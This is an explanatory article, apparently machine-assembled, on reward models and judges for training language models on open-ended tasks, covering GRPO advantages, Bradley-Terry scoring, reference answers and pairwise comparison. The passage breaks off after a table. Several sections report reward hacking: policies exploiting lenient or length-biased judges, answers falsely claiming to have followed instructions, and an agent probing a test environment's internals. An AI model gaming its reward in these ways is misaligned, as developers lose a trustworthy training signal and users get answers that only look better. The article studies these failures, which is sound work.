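# Reward models for open-ended tasks without ground-truth answers

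## What is a reward model, and what changes when a task has no correct answer?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares another model's answers so that developers can train that other model with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reinforcement learning late in training, once a model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. For a sum or a computer program, the reward can come from a few lines of code that check the answer. No such code can check an essay, a travel plan or a research report, so developers use reward models for these tasks.

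### One prompt, several attempts

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) works through an example in which the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The language model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to this prompt. Each complete answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. The rollouts in a group differ because the model picks each token (a word or a piece of a word) partly at random, according to the probabilities it computes. A scoring function then gives each rollout a reward, here 1 if the final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. The training program adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of better rollouts more probable and those of worse ones less probable, then repeats the process with new prompts.

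"Better" needs a yardstick, and a widely used algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes it from the group itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the formula:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

G is the number of rollouts in the group, and r_i is the reward of rollout i. The mean is the group's average reward, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures their spread. A_i is the rollout's advantage. If one of four rollouts reaches 77, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct rollout then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Positive advantages push the token's probability up, negative ones push it down, and larger magnitudes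 push harder. GRPO also has two terms that limit how far the policy moves in one update and how far it drifts from an earlier copy of itself. When all the rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

The training loop can improve a model greatly when the reward is reliable. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step, and rewarded only correct answers and a prescribed format. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

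The formula treats all rewards the same way, wherever they come from and whether or not they are correct. If a model scores four essays 1, 0, 0 and −1, the mean is 0, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

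### Where the reward comes from

A rule is the source of reward that takes the least compute. For the sum of primes, a program finds the number the policy put in a marked box and compares it with 77. For a programming task, it runs the submitted code against a set of tests. The same answer always gets the same reward, and no second model has to run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible.

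But rules can reject a correct answer because of how it is written. A program that only compares text will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, even though they are the same number. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested four mathematics checkers on rewritten answers guaranteed to be equivalent to the originals. Depending on the checker, between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites passed. Gupta and Joshi report that nearly everything such checkers accept is correct, but that on average they miss 7 to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42 to 65% in general science, where a correct answer can take many more forms.

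A language model can compare the policy's answer with the known correct one and decide whether they agree, even when they are written differently. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a case in which the correct answer was f(x) = 2x and the policy wrote exactly that inside a box. A strict rule rejected the answer because of the box, while OpenAI's model o3 accepted it. But o3 also gave credit for an answer that contained only part of the correct set. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a collection of competition problems, in which a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. So replacing a rule with a model does not always improve the grading, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) adds that a policy in training can exploit a model's leniency more easily.

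All these error rates could be measured because somebody knew the right answers. Tasks without a correct answer pose a different kind of problem. In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote about a fish in whose heart "the ocean grew"; the other built its poem on the idea that a goldfish remembers only three seconds, so every lap of the bowl feels new. A model can judge which poem is better, and GRPO can turn that verdict into an advantage. But there is no answer key to show that the verdict is wrong, so nobody can compute how often the model accepts bad poems.

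Without a correct answer, a reward model can only be compared with people's judgments, and people disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured how often two people preferred the same summary from a pair. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the labelers they had trained agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. That is a rather low ceiling for measuring a model, given that summaries at least have to be faithful to a text.

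A task is open-ended when it has neither a single right answer nor a test that can verify answers. A request for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers has endless correct solutions, but it isn't open-ended, because a few tests can verify any of them. Lambert, who took part in the work that named "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", recalls that the name was originally going to be "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The broader word "verifiable" covers tasks that have a test but no single right answer. Many prompts combine requirements that a program can check with others that it can't. One of Lambert's examples asks a museum curator for five obscure artifacts, each from a different culture and period, for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. A program can check that there are five artifacts, but whether the selection leaves visitors wondering, as the prompt also requires, is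 a matter of judgment.

### Learning a score from human comparisons

The classic reward model addresses this problem by learning to predict what people would prefer. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed people a Reddit post with two summaries of it and asked which was better. They collected about 64,000 comparisons. Their reward model was a language model with one added layer, which turned the model's internal representation of a post and a summary into a single numerical score.

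Comparisons do not come with scores attached, so the training needs a link between the two. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests between pairs, supplies it. The model assumes that every answer has a hidden strength p, and that answer A beats answer B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(s), and dividing above and below by exp(s_A) gives:

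P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

Training then minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the human choice:

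loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

The loss is about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen summary 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. The larger loss produces a larger correction to the model's parameters. Over thousands of pairs, these corrections bring the scores to the values that best reproduce the human choices. Although the finished model learned from pairs, it scores each new answer alone, and reinforcement learning uses that score as the reward.

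People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with a reward model to the human-written ones in the dataset 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. But a reward model's score is still a prediction of what people prefer. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the project, calls the reward model "only a proxy for human preferences" and reports that optimising against it for too long made the summaries worse. DeepSeek had the same problem five years later. It used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1, because more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality does not.

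### Judges that write before they decide

A Bradley-Terry model returns a number without an explanation. The newer alternative is to prompt a language model with instructions, the user's request and one or more answers. The model writes an evaluation and ends with a verdict in a fixed format, which a short program extracts. A model used this way is called a judge, and when its verdict serves as the reward in training, it is called a generative reward model. Papers such as *RRC* (2026) call the older, number-only kind discriminative.

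An early judge prompt from the chatbot evaluation MT-Bench, reprinted by Lambert, instructs the judge to explain briefly how two answers compare, then pick the better one or declare a tie. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate procedure for creative writing. Its judge first writes criteria for the particular request, then critiques both texts against those criteria, and finally scores each text from 0 to 10.

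The order matters because a language model generates each token from the tokens before it, so reasons can affect the verdict only if they come first. Whether they improve it depends on the reasons themselves. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a benchmark of difficult chat comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 76.1 without written criteria, 75.9 with its own criteria, and 77.8 when the researchers kept only criteria that had led to the right verdict. Google's smaller Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1, 64.0 and 68.0 in the same three conditions. The filter can't be used on new cases because it requires the right verdicts in advance, but the results suggest that a judge could improve by learning to write better criteria.

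Explaining its verdict does not by itself make a judge more accurate. Averaged over the benchmarks of Liu and colleagues, a judge working from a prompt alone scored 67.8 and a Bradley-Terry model 68.6. But a judge can write a new assessment of the same answer each time and may reach a different verdict, so it is worth running more than once, whereas a number-only model gives the same answer the same score every time.

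### Ground truth and reference answer

A judge's prompt often includes another answer alongside the policy's, and the judge's task depends on whether that answer is ground truth or a reference answer. Ground truth is an answer known to be correct, while a reference answer is a good answer used for comparison that isn't assumed to be the correct one. The two are easy to confuse because they can appear in the same place in a prompt.

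If the correct answer is 77, an answer of 78 is wrong and no answer can be better than 77, so the judge only has to check whether the policy's answer matches. When the judge compares a new poem by the policy with one of the goldfish poems, the new poem may be as good or better without sharing a single line with it. Matching the reference has no value in itself, and a policy that copied it word for word would deserve no more than a draw. The judge has to compare the quality of the two poems, and the policy's poem can win.

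When a task has no correct answer, a reference answer can still serve as a comparison point that the policy may beat. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a language model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a judge that grades answers to scientific and factual questions by how well they agree with the ground truth. For creative writing and similar requests, which "do not have a ground-truth answer", the developers still supply a reference answer, and the reward is −1, 0 or 1 depending on whether the policy's answer is worse, similar or better. A judge prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls one text "a high-quality reference answer" but lets the judge prefer either text. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, the dataset supplied human-written summaries as references, and the policy beat them more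 often than not.

Answer keys and reference answers for open-ended tasks also fail in different ways. An answer key can contain mistakes, which penalize policies for correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that wrong reference solutions affect 11% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The weakness of a mediocre reference answer is that it is easy to beat. A developer can replace it with a stronger one as the policy improves, whereas a correct answer such as 77 has no stronger version.

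Papers use the word "reference" inconsistently, which can mislead readers. Gupta and Joshi, like many authors, use it for the answer key in mathematics, which in the terms above is ground truth. A "reference model" is usually an earlier copy of the policy that keeps training from drifting, and is unrelated to reference answers or ground truth. Jia and colleagues call their method for creative writing "reference-free", but their judge compares each rollout with another drawn at random from the same group, which serves as the reference answer for that comparison.

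## How does one laboratory's full procedure work, from prompt to reward?

*MiniMax-M1* describes the full procedure for turning an open-ended prompt into a reward. MiniMax collects prompts, gathers good answers to them, builds a judge and uses it to pick one reference answer per prompt. It then rewards the policy based on whether its answers beat that reference. The description is short and explains the order of the steps much more clearly than how MiniMax carried out each one.

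### The prompts

Most of M1's reinforcement learning used tasks that a program can check: nearly 50,000 mathematics problems, about 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 programming problems and a few thousand repairs to real software. Another 25,000 samples, roughly 15% of the total, were "general domain" tasks, for which rule-based checking doesn't work well enough. Only some of these have ground-truth answers, and MiniMax doesn't say how many.

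For questions with ground truth, the judge grades answers on a five-level scale. MiniMax measured the judge's accuracy on human-labelled cases, including many that rule-based checkers got wrong. It also tested the judge by sampling several answers to each question and having the judge pick the best. Suppose at least one sampled answer is correct for 90 out of 100 questions, and the judge picks a correct one for 80. The judge has then missed 10 questions that a perfect judge would have got right. This second test doesn't work for poems, because they have no correct answers to count.

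The prompts without ground truth come from a large pool that MiniMax had tagged by type of request. Sampling by tag keeps any one type from dominating.

MiniMax first trains the policy only on tasks that rules can check, then gradually mixes in the general tasks, so that the policy keeps improving at mathematics and code while it learns to write.

### The reference answers and the judge

MiniMax first collects answers to each open-ended prompt from its own models and other companies'. It then evaluates their quality internally, though the report doesn't say whether people or models do this, or what standard an answer has to meet. This produces a set of candidate references. Once there is a judge, it makes the final choice among them.

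To test the judge, MiniMax built a benchmark from the preferences of several reliable human annotators, who judged blind. "Blind" could mean that they didn't know which model had written an answer, didn't see one another's verdicts, or both. MiniMax used the benchmark to look for errors and biases, and to refine the scoring criteria and the judge's prompt.

MiniMax also worked on the judge's training data, using methods it calls "multiple-blind consistent judgment" and "position-switched consistent judgment" but doesn't define. The names suggest that several independent judgments of the same pair have to agree, and that the verdict has to stay the same when the order of the answers is switched. For example, if a judge prefers whichever of two cover letters comes first, its verdict depends on their order and is weak evidence of which letter is better. A developer could drop that pair from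 the training data, label it a tie, or ask for more judgments, and each of these would fit the name but produce a different judge.

MiniMax then uses the finished judge to pick the reference answers. It runs a Swiss tournament "across the training dataset", in which candidates with similar records meet over a few rounds, so the judge doesn't have to compare every pair. The candidates are presumably answers to the same prompt, since answers to different prompts would be hard to compare. The tournament is meant to find the "most suitable" reference answer, which may mean the winner, though the wording also allows for a weaker one.

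### From verdict to advantage

During training, the judge compares each rollout with the reference for its prompt, and the verdict becomes a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Suppose the prompt asks for a speech for a colleague's retirement, and the policy writes eight speeches. Two beat the reference, three draw with it and three lose.

The mean reward is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 8 = −0.125. The average of the squared rewards is 5/8, so the standard deviation is √(0.625 − 0.125²), or about 0.78. M1 uses the same group-relative advantage as GRPO, which gives:

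| Verdict against the reference | Speeches | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 2 | 1 | 1.44 |
| Similar | 3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Worse | 3 | −1 | −1.12 |

The three speeches that only matched the reference still have a small positive advantage because they scored above the group's average, so training makes them slightly more likely.

One wrong verdict changes every advantage in the group. If the judge mistakes one of the draws for a win, the mean rises to 0 and the standard deviation to about 0.87. The misjudged speech gets an advantage of 1.15 instead of 0.16, so training reinforces it about seven times as strongly as it should. The advantages of the two real winners fall from 1.44 to 1.15, and those of the two remaining draws fall to 0. Because there are only three possible rewards, every error changes a rollout's reward by at least one full step.

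The same verdict can also produce very different advantages in different groups. If seven of the eight speeches lose and one draws, the mean is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The draw has an advantage of about 2.65, which is higher than that of the wins in the first group.

For prompts with explicit constraints, MiniMax adds a rule-based reward. If the prompt asks for a product description of at most 100 words, a program can count the words while the judge compares the description's quality with the reference's. MiniMax doesn't explain in the report how it combines the two rewards, so a description that beats the reference but runs to 130 words might get a positive, negative or zero reward.

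MiniMax then uses the advantage in CISPO, a training algorithm it introduced with M1. As the policy changes, so does the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the rollout was written. GRPO stops learning from a token once this ratio has moved too far in the direction of the advantage. MiniMax found that this kept its model from learning from rare but useful words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark a turn in the reasoning. CISPO limits the ratio but keeps learning from every token.

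MiniMax had tested M1's judges well, but they still tended to favour long answers. It therefore monitored the length of the policy's output during the run and recalibrated the judge when the policy began to exploit this bias.

### What the report leaves out

The description leaves out much of what someone would need to repeat the procedure. It omits the two consistency checks, the number of candidates per prompt, the number of tournament rounds, the size of the human test set and any figure for how often the judge agreed with the annotators.

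More importantly, no experiment isolates the effect of any single step. MiniMax compared CISPO with two other algorithms in a controlled test on mathematics, but it reports no similar test for the reward. One useful test would train one policy against references chosen by the tournament and another against references drawn at random from the same candidates. Another would compare a judge trained on the checked data with one trained on the unchecked data. Without such tests, we can't tell whether the tournament accounts for most of the benefit or none of it.

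The model's overall results can't settle this either. The main results table has no test of creative writing. The closest is MultiChallenge, which tests instruction following in multi-turn conversations. Both versions of M1 scored 44.7, against 45.0 for an updated DeepSeek-R1 and 56.5 for OpenAI's o3. Pretraining, imitation of good examples and the much larger set of mathematics and programming tasks all contributed to M1's score, so it is very weak evidence about the reference answers.

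### What other laboratories have disclosed

Other companies have handled the same problem with different combinations of judges, references and written criteria. Six months before M1, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described a reward model for creative writing that received only the question and the policy's answer, with no reference. DeepSeek trained it on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward, to make the model more reliable and reward hacking less likely.

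*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes two kinds of model-based reward. In the first, Alibaba supplies a reference answer and prompts an existing model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to score the policy's answer based on it. In the second, a reward model trained on human preferences scores the answer without a reference. The first kind sounds like MiniMax's procedure, but its stated benefit, avoiding the false rejections that strict rules produce, is one you would expect from a flexible answer key. Alibaba's references are therefore probably closer to ground truth than MiniMax's, at least for many of the prompts.

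A closer parallel is *Echo-N1* (2025), which describes training a model for empathetic conversation. Its judge compares each of the policy's replies with a reference. The developers also tested the reference's effect using WorldPM, a reward model that outputs only a number. In one run, the reward was WorldPM's raw score for the reply. In the other, it was the probability that the reply was better than a fixed reference taken from the preferred answers in their preference data. Reward hacking began after around 3,000 samples in the first run and around 4,000 in the second, so the reference delayed it but didn't prevent it. This is one comparison, and a judge that writes out its reasons might behave differently from a number-only model.

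#### Judging without an outside reference

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had its model judge its own answers. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model writes several answers to a prompt and then, as the critic, ranks them by comparing them in pairs. It uses three sets of written criteria, or rubrics. The core rubrics express the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, the prescriptive ones aim to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators write others for particular kinds of request. The model may weigh most of these rubrics against its own judgment, but Moonshot can make some of them mandatory.

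A critic that changes along with the policy could come to favor whatever the policy produces. To guard against this, Moonshot keeps training the critic on rollouts from tasks with verifiable answers, on the theory that better judgment on those tasks carries over to subjective ones. This is plausible for an essay that depends on sound reasoning, but less obviously so for a poem. In describing the method, Moonshot gives no measurement of how much carries over and no formula for turning the ranking into a reward.

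For instructions with constraints, Moonshot used both code and a judge to evaluate answers, much as MiniMax did. It also added a check for answers that contain false claims of having followed an instruction. A judge that accepts such a claim without verifying it would reward the policy for making it.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends generative reward models beyond chat to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents and other artifacts. These models give graded scores for qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal, in addition to the rewards for verified results. To limit reward hacking, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics, so a trick that satisfies one won't necessarily satisfy the others.

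NVIDIA describes the most detailed of these procedures in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It trained a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to imitate human ratings of paired answers. The model reasons about both answers, scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and then compares them on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The training data include every pair in both orders.

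The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 judgments, so NVIDIA arranges the answers in a circle and has the judge compare each one only with its two neighbours. This takes 16 judgments, and each answer appears first in one comparison and second in the other. An answer's basic reward is the average of its two scores, so an answer that scores 4 against one neighbour and 3 against the other earns 3.5.

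When two answers receive the same helpfulness score, the program uses the ranking to break the tie. It subtracts the ranking from 3.5, adds the result to the first answer's score, and subtracts it from the second's. If both scored 4 and the ranking is 3, which means a slight preference for the first, the scores become 4.5 and 3.5.

NVIDIA's circle takes as many judgments per rollout as M1's method, but an answer in the circle may have two strong neighbours or two weak ones, while all of M1's rollouts for a prompt are compared with the same reference. The helpfulness scores should reduce the effect of uneven neighbours if the judge applies the scale consistently, because they rate each answer separately. M1 has no such scale, but doesn't need one for this purpose because its rollouts share a reference.

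During training, the policy wrote longer and longer reasoning before its answers, even though the judge saw only the answers. NVIDIA therefore adjusts the rewards within each group so that the answer with the shortest reasoning gains half a point relative to the one with the longest. The shortest answer likewise gains half a point relative to the longest. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer each earn a further half-point bonus, but only if the response's basic reward is among the group's best. Verbosity fell by 30% during training, and NVIDIA reports no loss of accuracy.

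*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge and the same length adjustments, but compares all pairs of rollouts for each prompt instead of comparing them in a circle. With 16 rollouts, that would require 7.5 times as many judgments. The developers say they chose this method to get a higher-quality training signal, but they do not directly compare the two schemes.

NVIDIA also schedules this training differently from MiniMax. MiniMax trains M1 on open-ended tasks and tasks with verifiable answers in a single run. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback is a separate stage that follows training on verifiable tasks and software engineering.

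#### The most recent reports

Some developers now compute the advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) does this with MiniMax's CISPO, and Kimi K2.5 also omits the division. Applied to the retirement speeches, this would give the two winners an advantage of 1.125 each and the lone draw among seven losers 0.875. A win would then count for more than the draw, whereas with M1's formula the draw counted for almost twice as much as a win.

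The rewards in the Nemotron 3.5 Super experiments also differ more from M1's comparison with a reference. For tool use, the reward is the share of required criteria that the agent meets, minus a deduction for prohibited content. An unrequested side effect cuts the reward sharply, and an attempt to reach the hidden internals of the test environment brings a fixed −0.25. Criteria like these suit an agent that must update a customer's record without changing the rest of the database, but they would be harder to write for a speech.

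*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a later MiniMax paper, describes using pairwise comparison at an earlier stage, to select examples for the model to imitate. In M1, the comparisons supplied the reward. For office tasks whose results a program can't verify, MiniMax collects several candidate answers and compares them in pairs, looking at both the agent's steps and the finished document. A filter based on a rubric then removes candidates that aren't accurate or good enough.

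For role-play, MiniMax bases the reward on feedback from users of its products. It collects explicit feedback and indirect signs of approval, then tries to remove biases unrelated to quality. Its role-play benchmark counts failures, such as a character forgetting who they are, because these are clearly mistakes, while people disagree about what makes a story good. MiniMax reports that the benchmark's results correlate strongly with user engagement with the product.

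General tasks remain part of M2's reinforcement learning, alongside reasoning, coding and agent tasks. The reward combines the quality of the result, the agent's conduct along the way and the time it took. But the section on reward design doesn't explain how MiniMax measures the quality of an open-ended answer, and it mentions neither reference answers nor a Swiss tournament. MiniMax may have kept, changed or abandoned M1's procedure.

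## Why compare two answers instead of scoring one?

M1's judge decides whether a speech is better than a reference speech, which is called a pairwise judgment. DeepSeek-V3's reward model for creative writing scores one text at a time, which is called pointwise scoring. Pointwise scoring is simpler and often takes less compute. Developers who choose pairwise judgments instead usually do so because a judge's scores are too coarse and noisy to separate answers that the same policy wrote to the same prompt.

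### When every answer scores about 0.85

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for comparing answers when training agents that plan trips and write research reports. Early in training, such an agent produces some good travel plans and some useless ones, and a judge can easily give them different scores. As training goes on, useless plans become rare and the remaining plans resemble one another, so a judge scoring from 0 to 1 may put all of them between 0.8 and 0.9.

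The judge's scores don't become more consistent as the differences between plans shrink. It might give the same plan 0.83 once and 0.88 the next time, and it may favor longer plans. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a score as the plan's true quality plus noise. They expect the noise to grow as the plans become harder to tell apart, and they call the result "discriminative collapse".

Suppose the true quality of the plans in a group has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the noise has one of 0.05. If the two are unrelated, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the scores have a variance of 0.0004 + 0.0025 = 0.0029. Only about 14% of that comes from quality. Four plans with exactly these values could look like this:

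| Plan | True quality | Noise | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | −0.05 | 0.82 | −0.56 |
| B | 0.87 | +0.05 | 0.92 | 1.30 |
| C | 0.83 | +0.05 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.83 | −0.05 | 0.78 | −1.30 |

Plan A is better than plan C, but training makes A less likely and C more likely. Now suppose the noise stays the same but the plans differ much more, with true qualities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Quality then accounts for 94% of the variance in the scores. The advantages are 0.73, 1.21, −0.73 and −1.21, so training makes both good plans more likely and both bad ones less likely.

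The noise put A behind C, and GRPO amplifies that mistake when it divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.054 in the crowded group. The largest distance from the average is 0.07 in the crowded group and 0.25 in the varied one, but after the division the largest advantages are 1.30 and 1.21. A group whose plans hardly differ in quality therefore changes the policy about as much as a group with clear differences.

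*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) derives the same effect for noisy rewards in general. It also tests leaving out the division, as Kimi K2.5 does, which improved both the quality and the variety of the policy's answers when used with a Bradley-Terry reward model. So a developer can stop the magnification without comparing answers, although noise will still outweigh differences in quality in a crowded group.

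Scoring errors are harmless when they are the same for every plan. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the error in a rollout's distance from the group average is its own noise minus the group's average noise. If a judge overrates every plan by 0.1, the average also rises by 0.1 and no advantage changes. Errors that differ from plan to plan don't cancel. With the crowded group's spread and noise, eight rollouts, and normally distributed errors, a plan one standard deviation better than average would get a positive advantage only about two times in three.

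Zhang and colleagues looked for this problem in a group of rollouts that the policy had written for one example query during training. The judge scored every rollout once to measure how widely the scores varied across the group. It then rescored all of them in several independent rounds to measure how much the score of the same rollout varied. This noise was comparable to the spread across the group. The spread from a single round already includes noise, so if the two are equal, almost none of the spread reflects quality. But the paper's text gives no figures for either quantity, and one query can't show how often the scores in a group are this close together.

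### Are comparisons more reliable?

When a judge scores answers in separate calls, it may apply a stricter standard in one call than in the next. If it sees the answers together, it should apply the same standard to all of them. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tested this by having a judge assess the same fixed answers repeatedly. The rewards had an average variance of 0.026 when the judge scored each answer separately, and 0.016 when it ranked the answers to a prompt together. This is good evidence that ranking is more consistent, but not that it is more accurate, since a judge that always preferred the longest answer would also be perfectly consistent.

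*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) also measured how well two judge models agreed on which of six pieces of advice were better for the same situation, across 300 situations. The correlation between the judges was 0.71 when they compared each piece with a reference and 0.36 when they scored each piece on its own. To reach a reliability of 0.8, a developer would need about seven separate scores per piece but fewer than two comparisons. The comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings more often, with an accuracy of 0.73, versus 0.63 to 0.69 for separate scores.

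Those figures are for particular qualities of advice. For overall quality, separate scores were already more reliable, at 0.59 for answers from one policy and 0.78 for answers from different policies. Zhang and colleagues would predict the lower figure for one policy, since its answers tend to be more alike.

Close calls are still hard when answers are compared. In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that scores 0.2 higher than another wins only 55% of the time. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found that judges' inconsistencies come mostly from closely matched pairs, where a mistake has little effect on the overall ranking. This helps when the texts vary in quality, because the easy pairs largely determine the ranking, but late in training a group of rollouts may contain no easy pairs. Ranking also adds noise, because it orders answers even when they are equally good.

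In *ArenaRL*, agents trained on rankings did far better than agents trained on pointwise scores. But the ranking judge also saw the agents' reasoning and tool use, while the pointwise judge saw only their final answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparing.

### Do judges prefer answers that are actually better?

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) used questions with known answers to test whether pairwise preferences follow quality. The paper ranked between 10 and 27 language models on each of five benchmarks, which included graduate-level science questions and school mathematics. The main judge, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, saw two models' answers to the same question, but not the correct answer, and chose the one it was more confident was right. A Bradley-Terry model turned thousands of these choices into a ranking, which the paper compared with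 the ranking by accuracy.

On four of the five benchmarks, the two rankings disagreed about only 6 to 9% of the pairs of models. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, of which gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% correctly. When gpt-oss-20b compared answers, it still put 80% of the pairs in the right order, versus 62% when it marked each answer right or wrong separately. OpenAI's o3, which answered 59.3% of the questions correctly, did about equally well with both methods. Comparing also beat separate marking for three of the four weak judges tested, so it seems to help most when the judge couldn't do the task itself.

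In about 58% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the comparison. Rankings based only on these pairs were less accurate but still put 84% of the model pairs in the right order. One reason was that some models kept going after their final answer and repeated themselves, which Remeli and Hardt call "echo". They found that when both answers were right or both were wrong, adding repetition to one answer cut its chance of winning the judge's comparison from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was right, adding repetition had no clear effect.

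Echo happened to be a useful cue because less accurate answers contained more of it. But open-ended tasks have no correct answer to check the judge against when such a cue misleads it, and a policy in training could learn to write answers that look better to the judge without being better. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models trained to win comparisons.

Their result also applies to models rather than single answers. On one benchmark, each model took part in more than 5,000 comparisons, so most random errors averaged out, whereas M1's procedure, as described, uses only one comparison per rollout. The experiment shows that judges' preferences contain information about quality, but not that a single verdict is reliable enough to serve as a reward.

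### What comparing costs

Comparing every pair among n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, which is 28 for 8 answers and 4,950 for 100. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number. Pointwise scoring takes n judgments, and each new answer adds one more.

Comparisons also don't put answers to different prompts on a common scale. Suppose a policy writes eight excellent cover letters and eight bad limericks. If a judge compares the letters only with each other and the limericks only with each other, the average win rate is 50% in both groups. The best limerick may win every comparison and still be bad. Remeli and Hardt note the same limitation in their rankings, which can't show that every model fails at a task.

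GRPO doesn't need a common scale, because it subtracts each group's average score and so discards the fact that the letters were better than the limericks. A developer does need a common scale for other purposes, such as checking whether the policy is improving, finding prompts where it fails, or filtering out every answer below a certain standard.

A pairwise verdict also leaves out the reasons for it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer can always derive a preference from two pointwise scores, but can't recover the scores from a preference. For example, if a rubric has equally weighted criteria for the final answer and the supporting reasoning, a response that meets only the first ties with one that meets only the second. A pairwise label records the tie but not which criterion each response failed.

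### Training a pointwise judge on comparisons

Most human preference data consist of pairs, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score answers consistently. *IRPM* (Song, Xie et al., 2026) and *CE-RM* (Hu, He et al., 2026) use such pairs to train judges. Like a Bradley-Terry model, these judges score one answer at a time, but they write an evaluation first.

#### IRPM

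In Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling (IRPM), the judge evaluates each answer in a pair four times, without seeing the two answers together. Each time, it writes a critique and gives a score. An evaluation of the answer that people preferred earns a reward of 1 if its score is above the rejected answer's average score, and −1 otherwise. An evaluation of the rejected answer earns 1 if its score is below the preferred answer's average.

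Suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 8, 7, 7 and 4, averaging 6.5, and the rejected answer gets 7, 6, 5 and 4, averaging 5.5. The evaluations that gave the preferred answer 8, 7 and 7 earn a reward of 1 because those scores are above the rejected answer's average, and the one that gave it 4 earns −1. The evaluations that gave the rejected answer 6, 5 and 4 earn 1 because those scores are below the preferred answer's average, and the one that gave it 7 earns −1. GRPO then reinforces the evaluations with higher rewards within each set of four. If the annotators considered the preferred answer much better, its scores must exceed the rejected answer's average by a full point to earn 1.

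Song and colleagues also tried a reward that grew with the gap between the two answers' scores. The judge pushed its scores further apart, and training collapsed. The reward of 1 or −1 avoids this because it doesn't increase once the order is right.

They trained a pairwise judge, a Bradley-Terry model and an IRPM judge on the same roughly 21,000 pairs, all starting from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters:

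| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Bradley-Terry | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |

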